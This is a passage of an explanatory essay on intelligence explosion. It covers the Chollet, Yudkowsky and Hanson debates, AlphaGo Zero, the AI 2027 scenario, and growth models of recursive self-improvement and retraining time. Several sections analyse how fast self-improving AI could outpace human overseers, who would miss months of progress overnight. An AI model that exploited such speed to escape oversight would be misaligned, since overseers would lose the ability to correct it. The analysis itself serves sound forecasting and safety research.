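François Chollet, an AI researcher who created a widely used neural-network library, rejected the idea of a runaway self-improving AI in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that intelligence is always fitted to a situation, that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that the environment is what currently limits human intelligence. On this view, most of what people can do depends on civilisation, and improving one brain or program would leave the rest of the system unchanged.

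Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and the money spent on them have grown exponentially, but in his judgement progress has been roughly linear, because easy discoveries come first and larger communities spend more time on communication. He concluded that intelligence will also keep growing linearly, according to the online magazine Mind Matters (2018).

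Chollet mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects on the world. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee that grows up in a city with schools and libraries does not become a scientist, so brains matter as well as surroundings.

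The evidence from science is harder to dismiss, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Chollet drew. Suppose he is right, and every further unit of progress takes twice the research effort of the one before. If the effort doubles every twenty years, science advances one unit every twenty years. Now suppose that AI systems multiply the effort a thousandfold in a single year. That is ten doublings, enough for ten units, or two centuries of progress at the old rate. Diminishing returns would then slow things down again unless the effort kept multiplying. Chollet's own premises thus allow a large burst of progress, though not one that continues by itself. (Whether progress in AI software faces returns as poor as this is a question of measurement.)

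Large language models have since complicated his argument about culture. They owe much of their ability to text written by millions of people, which supports the view that human intelligence resides partly in civilisation. But a network can absorb much of that culture within months of training, and each copy retains it even when cut off from the outside world. An isolated copy would still lack feedback from its environment, such as from laboratories, users and new experiments.

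### The Go programs

In October 2017, the debate gained a test case in AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned the board game Go from only the rules. After 36 hours of training, it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to none. A larger version, trained for 40 days, became stronger still.

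The program taught itself in a loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these suggestions to explore many continuations, and so picks better moves than the network would alone.
3. The program plays complete games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game.
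5. The improved network guides the next search, which is now better too.

AlphaZero, announced that December, applied nearly the same method to other games. After four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, and it took less than two hours to overtake Elmo, a leading program for the Japanese game shogi. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake the program that had beaten Lee, according to DeepMind's first report, or thirty hours, according to the version published a year later.

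Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program became stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had built it with a simple design, without buying parts from specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, with no AI rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky said he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

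Hanson thought the evidence from AlphaGo Zero was slight. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. He argued that systems that do a wide range of work combine many tools in complicated ways, and that most of the effort goes into the details. One game therefore gave little information about how much complexity a system as broad as the human mind would need.

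Both had a point, but the short training times depended on a great deal of computation. Yudkowsky mentions that AlphaGo Zero uses four of Google's AI chips, but that is what the finished program needed to play, and training took far more. In the three days, it played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, about 1,500 searches had to run in parallel throughout. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play as many games.

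AlphaZero's famously fast progress required a data centre, even for a task as narrow as chess. It used 5,000 chips for four hours just to generate its games, a total of 20,000 chip-hours. The same work would take about 104 days on the sealed eight-chip server from the earlier examples.

Go also has a perfect simulator. A computer can apply the rules without error, and every game ends with a definite winner, so a program can test millions of ideas and get a correct result for each almost at once. It can also play against itself, so its opponent is never too weak or too strong to learn from. AI R&D has no comparable way to test whether a new training method produces a better general system. Researchers usually have to train one and then argue about which tests show that it is better. Self-improvement could be very quick on some smaller tasks that resemble a game, such as making a piece of code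 run faster on a given chip, because each test takes seconds and gives a number.

AlphaGo Zero became better at Go over three days of training, but it did not improve its own method of learning. The search, the training rule and the size of the network stayed as DeepMind's researchers had designed them. The three days therefore show how fast a machine can master a fixed, fully specified problem. The researchers were still the ones improving AI, and that work took years.

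### Which expectations held up?

Later systems support Yudkowsky's view on generality. Developers found that one fairly simple design, the transformer, can learn to translate, write code and answer questions about law or medicine, whereas Hanson had expected many specialised programs, each with its own components. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in a later comment on Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which an off-the-shelf architecture and a great deal of computing power beat many specialised algorithms.

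The picture of an AI built in a basement fails on the amount of computing power needed. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind comparable to a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, perhaps even one from 1996, and he expected a well-designed AI to need little data. That may yet prove possible, but the systems that came first learned from trillions of tokens on thousands of chips, and the companies that train them spend more than any small secret project could raise. Hanson had argued that content matters more than Yudkowsky allowed, and a simple architecture did turn out to need an enormous amount of it.

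Hanson was also more accurate about sharing between AI projects. Yudkowsky predicted that projects would have great difficulty trading what their systems had learned, but today a developer can download a trained network and adapt it to a new purpose in an afternoon. Laboratories use similar designs, researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and competitors have often matched a leading model within months. Still, only a handful of companies train the most capable systems, so the broad economy of AI suppliers that Hanson described has not emerged.

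AI help with research has arrived gradually, much as Christiano's argument implies. Early programming assistants completed a line or two at a time. Later ones wrote whole functions, then worked through longer tasks on their own while people chose the goals and checked the results. In 2008 Yudkowsky listed a path in which programmers with only partial insight use huge amounts of hardware to bring an AI to average human ability, without the AI improving itself. He thought this less likely than the alternatives and said this outcome would count against him to some degree. He has since acknowledged that systems became general with less complexity than he had expected, and that AI might therefore stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

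None of this settles what happens once AI can do all of the research. Yudkowsky also predicted that an AI would not rise smoothly past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion, and gradual progress toward that level does not test what happens beyond it. Christiano's forecast is also untested, because world output has not yet doubled within four years.

### AI 2027 and a takeoff in stages

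The best-known recent fast scenario, *AI 2027*, is set in a large company rather than a basement. Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American laboratory called OpenBrain, which uses each model to help build the next. The scenario and its supplement on takeoff speed divide the process into four milestones. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

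| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Time since the last milestone | Time for humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The work of the best human programmer in AI research, faster and in many copies | March 2027 | – | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 | 5 months | about 4 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best human's | November 2027 | 3 months | about 19 years |
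| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task much better than the best human | December 2027 | 1 month | about 95 years |

The three steps would take people about 118 years, but in the scenario they take nine months. Progress is about ten times faster than the human rate in the first step, 76 times in the second and over 1,100 times in the third. In Bostrom's terms this is a moderate takeoff, although the last step comes close to a fast one.

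The scenario also separates how fast the AI thinks from how fast research advances. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, which the forecasters equate to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times faster, because coding is just one part of research and the experiments still need chips. By the final month, research advances at more than 1,100 times the human rate, so overseers who left for twelve hours overnight would miss about nineteen months of ordinary progress. The AI would have the company's data centres to work with, and would follow nine months of increasingly capable predecessors that everyone at OpenBrain had been using.

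## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

In *AI 2027*, each step between milestones would take human researchers about five times as long as the one before. The steps still get shorter, because the pace of research rises more than sevenfold each time. If it rose only threefold each time, the second step would take about eight months instead of three, and the third about thirteen instead of one.

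In any self-improvement loop, an improvement makes the researcher better but also uses up one of the easier improvements. The loop speeds up if the researcher's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining work, and fades if it grows more slowly.

### Three versions of the same question

Bostrom expresses the race as a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on takeoff speed, gives it as:

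rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of work going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that work. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the first divided by the second, so predicting its growth requires knowing how both change. Suppose the AI does all the work, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls.

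A reader of *Superintelligence 6* found Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance weak because it relies mainly on surpluses of unused hardware and learning material. Each surplus can give only one boost, and developers have probably used both up already. If so, the argument for a fast takeoff has to rest on a huge increase in optimisation power. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance also lacks a unit, so whether recalcitrance is constant depends on how one measures improvement. If software needs half as much computing power each year to do the same work, its work per chip grows exponentially, but the number of halvings grows by only one a year.

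The last step of Chalmers's argument goes from an AI slightly better than the best human to one as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. This step depends on his proportionality thesis, that smarter designers can build proportionately smarter machines. Where the thesis doesn't hold, the gains can shrink with each generation, and the loop fades. Chalmers thought denying the thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 commentators on his paper discussed it.

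In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the fullest early treatment of the issue, which he calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The team pulled out a control rod in stages, and after each pull but the last, the neutron level rose and then steadied because *k* was still below 1. After the last pull *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

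Those fourteen doublings multiplied the neutrons about 16,000 times. They took so long because the reaction would have died away without the 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds, or a tenth of a second each. So *k* determines whether a chain reaction grows, and the delay between generations strongly affects how fast it grows.

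Yudkowsky uses *k* to sort opinions about AI into three scenarios:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more work, as when a fixed chess program gets steadily stronger only by using exponentially more computing power. Suppose that *w* units of work on self-improvement return log(*w*) extra units. A million units then return six (in base 10), and reinvesting those six adds less than three millionths of a unit.
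- **Combustion (*k* just above 1).** AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows exponentially. Growth gets gradually faster, and no single AI matters much.
- **Explosion (*k* far above 1).** An AI reinvests in its own speed, size and algorithms without waiting for new factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the third scenario but considered the size of the returns an open problem, and he called for models that past observations could contradict. The fizzle also occurs in Chalmers's account, when each generation passes on less than it received, and in Bostrom's, when recalcitrance grows faster than the effort to improve the system. In all three accounts, improvements become harder to find faster than the improver gets better.

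### The growth model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. A computer runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software needs half as much computing power, so the same computer can run two researchers.

Suppose an AI starts out writing one paper a month, and its research speed doubles after two papers. If each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last (3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the whole infinite series finishes in eight months. If each takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. At the break-even point, the number of papers needed doubles each time, and every doubling takes two months. Research gets harder in all three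 cases, so showing that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show that the loop will fade.

Economists have a standard model for this, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take from work on economic growth by Charles Jones and apply to AI. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much useful work a given stock of chips can do with it, and let *E* be research effort. Then

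dS/dt = S^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ describes how well effort adds up when many researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt)/S = E^λ / S^β

For a team of fixed size, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If β is 0.5, for example, the rate halves by the time the software is four times as good.

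Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many copies, so *E* is proportional to *S*. Apart from a constant, the growth rate becomes

(dS/dt)/S = S^(λ−β)

The growth rate of *S* rises as *S* rises if λ is greater than β. The returns to research are *r* = λ/β. A loop with *r* above 1 is a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms drive growth while the hardware stays the same. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

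The table uses λ = 0.5 and a first doubling time of one month. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guesses that full automation might shorten this to a month or two.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to 1,000 times better | Time to a million times better | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 21 months | 9.6 years | infinite |
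| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months | infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 7.8 months | 12.2 months | 17.8 months |
| 2 | 0.84 | 5.2 months | 6.1 months | 6.3 months |

The last column adds up every doubling, however short. For *r* = 1.2 the sum is

1 + 0.944 + 0.891 + … = 1/(1 − 0.944) = 17.8 months,

and for *r* = 2 it is

1 + 0.841 + 0.707 + … = 1/(1 − 0.841) = 6.3 months.

As with the older speed schedules, no real system reaches the infinity at the end. Software can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips, and near that limit *r* must fall to zero because further research would no longer improve the software. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised models with this kind of singular growth. The finite totals also assume that no step in the loop takes a fixed minimum time.

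The loop with *r* = 0.7 fades, but it still makes the software a thousand times better in under two years. Forethought works through a similar case without any loss from duplicated work (λ = 1), where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, a thirtyfold improvement in ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this with how fast leading AI systems improve today from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. So the threshold at *r* = 1 determines whether a loop can sustain its pace, and a loop below it can still improve software quickly before it fades.

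An explosion need not happen overnight. With *r* = 2, a doubling fits into a twelve-hour night only after 24 doublings. By then the software is about 17 million times better than at the start, and the overseers have had six months to notice. With *r* = 1.2 it takes 72 doublings, an improvement of about five billion trillion times. Every time in the table scales with the length of the first doubling, so the entire series would fit into one night at *r* = 2 only if the first doubling took less than two hours.

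### Estimating r from past progress

We can estimate *r* before AI automates research, because human research should follow the same curve. In the model, software improves at a steady exponential rate only if *S*^β and *E*^λ grow equally fast, because the model divides one by the other. That happens when software grows *r* times as fast as research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months while the number of researchers doubles every twelve, *r* is 1.5. *r* is also the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

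Most of the estimates Forethought collects come from the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch measured the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy, which halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
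| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (optimising a quantity under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is Forethought's own rough calculation. The typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of American programming jobs grew about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4, though Forethought advises treating this result with especially great caution.

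No published estimate in this set covers language models, the systems most likely to do the automated research. Forethought reports only that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch put *r* for language models at least as high as for image recognition. Forethought then adjusts the estimates both up and down, reaching a best guess of 1 to 4. Better ways of using a finished model multiply the gains from more efficient training, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Improvements that let a system do new things might double it again, because efficiency measures mostly don't capture them.

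But researchers made all these discoveries while their computers were rapidly getting more powerful, and the bigger experiments they could run may explain some of the progress. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its guess for *r* to between 0.5 and 2. If the first doubling takes one month and λ is 0.5, a thousandfold improvement takes about six years when *r* is 0.5 and five months when *r* is 2.

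Three further weaknesses affect the data:

- A count of researchers says nothing about how good they are or how much of their effort went into efficiency.
- The image-recognition estimate is about the cost of *training* a program. In the model, improvements add researchers by cutting the cost of *running* one, and the two costs need not fall together.
- Any error in either growth rate passes straight into *r*.

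Figures for language models show how much the last of these matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software progress cuts the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year, while staff numbers at leading laboratories grow by a factor of 2 to 3. If progress and staff growth are both threefold, *r* is 1, the value they adopt. If progress is tenfold and staff growth twofold, *r* is 3.3. They also cite a study that found only 1.5-fold progress a year for small training runs, which would make *r* about 0.4 with threefold staff growth. The same method can therefore predict either a quick fade or a rapid explosion, depending on which estimates are used.

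### When AI does only part of the research

The model predicts an explosion from an *r* above 1 only if the improvements feed back fully into research. In an earlier report, Davidson estimated *r* for computer hardware at about 7, higher than any of the estimates for software, yet hardware progress has not exploded. Engineers design chips, and a chip that is twice as good doesn't double the number of engineers.

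Partial automation needs one more number, φ (phi), for how strongly better software raises research effort. Under full automation on fixed chips φ is 1, because twice as good software means twice as much effort. If φ is 0.5, a doubling of software raises effort by only 41%. Writing *L* for the contribution of human researchers, effort is

E = L · S^φ

and the loop sustains its own acceleration only if *r* · φ is greater than 1. Below that threshold, software still improves for as long as the human contribution keeps growing. If *L* grows at a rate *g*, software settles at the rate

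r · g / (1 − r · φ)

Without feedback the rate would be *r* · *g*, so the loop multiplies the rate by 1/(1 − *r* · φ). If *r* · φ is 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI help, and if it is 0.9, ten times as fast. In both cases the growth rate falls towards zero once the human contribution stops growing. Fermi's pile behaved the same way before the last pull of the rod, when fission multiplied neutrons from other sources but could not sustain the reaction alone.

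The speedup fades sooner if the AI's help never improves. Suppose a new assistant makes every researcher five times as productive but never gets better. With λ at 0.5, software growth immediately becomes 2.2 times faster. If the workforce stays the same size, the rising difficulty of further improvements returns growth to its original rate by the time the software is 5^*r* times better, which is about sevenfold for *r* = 1.2.

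Partial automation can also produce a temporary explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two processes each use half the compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, overall efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have limited room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip. AI is likely to help most where a computer can easily check the result. From outside, a growth spurt could look like the start of a sustained explosion.

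Their paper expresses the threshold in terms a laboratory could measure. It uses Epoch AI's public capabilities index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, and infers from past data that each doubling of effective compute (training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, each doubling of software has to double research effort to reach the threshold, so each point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

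For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues take a fourfold productivity gain that researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported for themselves and spread it over the 16 points between Anthropic's models of early 2025 and those of 2026. This gives a gain of about 9% per point, which makes *r* · φ roughly 0.56. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

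Their conclusion depends heavily on *r*, the return to research. If *r* were 2, which is still within Forethought's range, the required gain would fall below 8% a point, and the same 9% would exceed it. Better surveys of productivity alone can't settle the question while *r* remains so uncertain.

A second threshold comes from Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, who adapts an idea that epidemiologists use for the spread of disease. His "recursive reproduction number" is

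R = χ · a / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit which survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it's below 1. This is the same race in another form, with a separate term to account for improvements that never make it into the next system.

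Burtsev illustrates the threshold with simulations. Without feedback, AI takes 72 years to go from human level to superintelligence. Feedback that stays below the threshold shortens this to 53 years, and feedback that rises slightly above it for a while shortens it to 12. In his strongest case, the transition takes a little over five months. He chose the inputs to show different kinds of behaviour and says no direct measurements exist for the most important inputs, so the results are not forecasts. We can't yet use his threshold to tell whether real AI development has crossed it.

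Even so, two of its consequences are useful. In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't move *R* across the threshold, so fast progress alone is not a sign of an explosion. Also, several laboratories can form a self-sustaining loop together, even if none has one alone, when each builds on the others' discoveries. A machine taken out of such a network and sealed in a box would lose those connections, so it might improve for a while and then slow down.

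### Can anyone extrapolate this far?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. The growth model makes its assumptions explicit, so they are easier to criticize. It extrapolates from half a dozen noisy estimates, mostly from fields other than language models, to conditions nobody has observed.

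The extrapolation goes far beyond the image-recognition data, which cover about 13 doublings of efficiency over ten years, while the research workforce grew at a human pace. An automated laboratory might multiply its research effort a thousandfold within months. Nobody has seen what happens to λ when that many researchers, all copies of one AI model with the same blind spots, work on the same problem. Nothing guarantees that *r* will stay constant, either. The good returns of the past may be typical only of a young field, and the model cannot predict when they will end.

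Forethought accepts much of this and says that a mistake about the form of the relationship could overturn its analysis. It defends the form by pointing to transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, across several orders of magnitude. These curves measure production rather than research, so they support the model only indirectly, but they show that such regularities sometimes last far longer than a cautious observer would have assumed.

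Estimates that run from 0.4 to 4 are too noisy to establish whether *r* · φ will stay below 1, so they don't justify confidence that the loop will fade or that it will speed up. Forethought claims only that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" once AI can do all of the research. A large burst of progress is much easier to defend than an explosion, because it can happen with an *r* of 0.7, provided that automation makes the first few doublings fast and the returns don't collapse immediately.

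This reply gives much less support to an overnight jump, which requires returns to stay high through a very large number of doublings. Forethought expects room for improvement above the human level mainly because training an automated researcher will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. If the gap were a thousandfold, software could double ten times before it learned as efficiently as a person. It might then surpass the brain's efficiency, but at *r* = 2 and with a first doubling of one month, it would need fourteen more doublings beyond that point before the next one could happen overnight.

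## How does the time needed to build each new system limit the speed?

The growth model sets no minimum on the time software takes to double. After enough doublings, it allows the next to happen overnight and a later one within a minute, because it treats every improvement as taking effect as soon as a researcher thinks of it. But an AI that designs a better successor gains nothing from the design until the successor is trained and running. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this delay, the generation time, largely determines what kind of explosion is possible.

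### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The usual equation for self-improvement makes the rate of progress depend on a power of the current level. If *A* is capability,

dA/dt = k · A^p

With *p* = 1, growth is exponential. With any *p* above 1, however slightly, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call the line it climbs towards a vertical asymptote, and Ord calls this kind of growth singular. The equation has no room for anything between exponential and singular growth, and Ord shows that this is a result of the formula chosen. Suppose instead that the rate is any function *f(A)*. A small gain *dA* then takes a time *dA/f(A)*, and the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

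t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, growth is singular, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time. The total is finite for *f(A)* = *A*² but infinite for *f(A)* = *A* · log(*A*). In the second case, capability never becomes infinite, but it eventually overtakes every exponential. It squares at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

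Growth like this could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each learned from the others, becoming slightly more productive as the total rose. Ord admits that the zone is narrow in continuous equations, and that a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would push growth out of it. The zone becomes much wider once the equations include the generation time.

In a continuous equation, every gain is instantly available for making the next one. This approximation works well when the steps are short. The howl of a microphone near its loudspeaker, for example, builds in steps of perhaps a tenth of a second, too brief for most people to notice. But the steps in AI development can last months. If every generation takes the same time, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total at that date is finite, whatever rule sets the size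 of the gains.

The table compares three imaginary systems that start with a capability of 2, in arbitrary units, and need three months for their first generation.

| Time | Doubles every 3 months (exponential) | Squares every 3 months (faster than exponential) | Doubles, each generation half as long as the last (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 months | 4 | 4 | 8 |
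| 1 hour before 6 months | 4 | 4 | 8,192 |
| 6 months | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 12 months | 32 | 65,536 | – |
| 24 months | 512 | about 10^77 | – |

The third system has reached only 8,192 an hour before it becomes infinite. It becomes infinite because infinitely many further generations fit into that last hour. The second system gains far more per generation but never becomes infinite. Yet if its rule, which adds *A*² − *A* in each generation, is turned into a continuous rate of growth, the equation reaches infinity after about two months, before the first real generation would have finished.

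Ord proves that singular growth requires capability to rise without bound and generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He calls the second requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* as long as the first, the total time is infinite, and even enormous gains per generation can't make up for that. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long, the total is about a hundred times the length of the first generation, and even small, shrinking gains are enough, provided that they add up without limit. Yudkowsky's 1996 schedule meets the condition because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

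Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Between months 9 and 12, the second system in the table grows from 256 to 65,536, which is eight doublings, or one every eleven days on average. But all of that growth comes on the last day, when a new system replaces the old one, so an overseer who checked every morning would see no change until then.

There is almost certainly some shortest possible generation, and Ord thinks this limit is a particularly likely reason for an explosion to lose its singular form. Suppose the third system can't complete a generation in less than a week. It reaches that limit after its fourth generation, a little before six months, and then doubles once a week. About fifty doublings a year is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Ord therefore sketches an explosion in phases: progress at a human pace, acceleration as automation shortens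 the loop, a steady and much faster exponential, and finally a levelling-off as the room for improvement runs out.

Ord does not find this reassuring. Even if self-improvement only made progress ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he says self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he considers one credible.

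### Where the months go

How short a generation could become depends on its stages, which have little in common. One stage is post-training, the later training in which the model practises on scored tasks.

| Stage | What sets the pace | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Thinking | Faster thinking, more copies |
| Experiment | Computation for test runs | Smaller test models, better predictions from partial runs |
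| Training run | Computation, in steps that follow one another | More efficient algorithms, more chips, a less ambitious model |
| Post-training | Practice tasks, scoring and repeated attempts | Faster text generation, fewer failed attempts |
| Testing | How long the test tasks take | Automatic scoring, many tests in parallel |
| Deployment | Loading the model, safety checks, decisions by people | Using the model inside the laboratory before any public release |

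Leading companies rarely publish how long their models take to build. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports this for an open language model with 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Training and evaluating the model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The main run took about 44 days, partly on half the cluster. Two short stages that refined the model's skills and taught it to handle long documents took two and a half days. Post-training took about nine days because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. The total excludes most of the research that produced the training recipe.

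Some training stages take longer than their share of the computation suggests. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another language model, estimates that training took about 250,000 chip-hours in total. The main run used 94% of that. A middle stage used 5% but lasted a week on 64 chips. Post-training used under 2% and ran the chips at less than a tenth of their capacity. Better engineering alone might make a stage like that much shorter.

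Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) puts the training time for the largest models at about three months. More recently, the blogger alby13 (2026) reported Elon Musk as saying that his company takes about two months to complete the first training stage of a model with 10 trillion weights.

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the time spent training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to stop growing at around nine months. The reason for a limit is that a developer who wants the best possible model on a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better algorithms and chips. If these improve together at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years is worth

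L · e^(−g·L)

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips give 1.35 times as much computation for the money. That makes *g* about 1.4 and the longest sensible run 8.6 months.

The same formula implies that if AI made software improve ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about a month, because a longer run would end with a model built on outdated methods. Developers would then have good reason to shorten their runs without waiting for a technical breakthrough.

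The interval between model releases differs from the generation time. Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, but that estimate was out of date by the end of 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. A new release doesn't always require a new main training run, and runs can overlap. alby13 describes Musk's company as training seven models at once. If a laboratory starts a three-month run every month, it finishes a model every month, but each model starts training before the previous two are ready, so neither could be used to build it. Releases can therefore become more frequent without shortening the self-improvement loop.

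### Does retraining block the loop?

Forethought concludes that months of retraining between generations would slow the acceleration of a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it, contrary to a common objection. It argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. An algorithm that needs half the computation can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good model in half the time.

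Forethought's rough central guess is that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of research doubles, though it considers anything from two to more than ten possible. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long, which requires one more doubling of software. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are needed, so retraining slows the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest the most.

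The 20% figure assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. It also assumes that they can spread training across more chips if necessary, which has a limit because each adjustment of the weights depends on the one before. Forethought's second calculation drops the gradual shortening and assumes that AI takes over all research suddenly, just after a 100-day run, when software is already improving about ten times faster than today. Half of the computing power then goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the model further. Progress is slow at first because the model has already had 100 days of training, and new algorithms make little difference until the laboratory has spent a comparable amount of computation using them. After 60 days, the model's effective training computation has grown only 1.6-fold.

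The table gives the number of months before this model reaches infinity.

| Doublings of software before the pace of research doubles | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long if it starts after a 100-day training run, and about twice as long if it starts after a 30-day run. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or AI systems find large improvements that need no retraining. The calculation treats training as continuous, so it sets no minimum time for each generation. With a minimum like the one Ord describes, growth would become exponential, though still fast, before the dates in the table.

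### How quick and how big?

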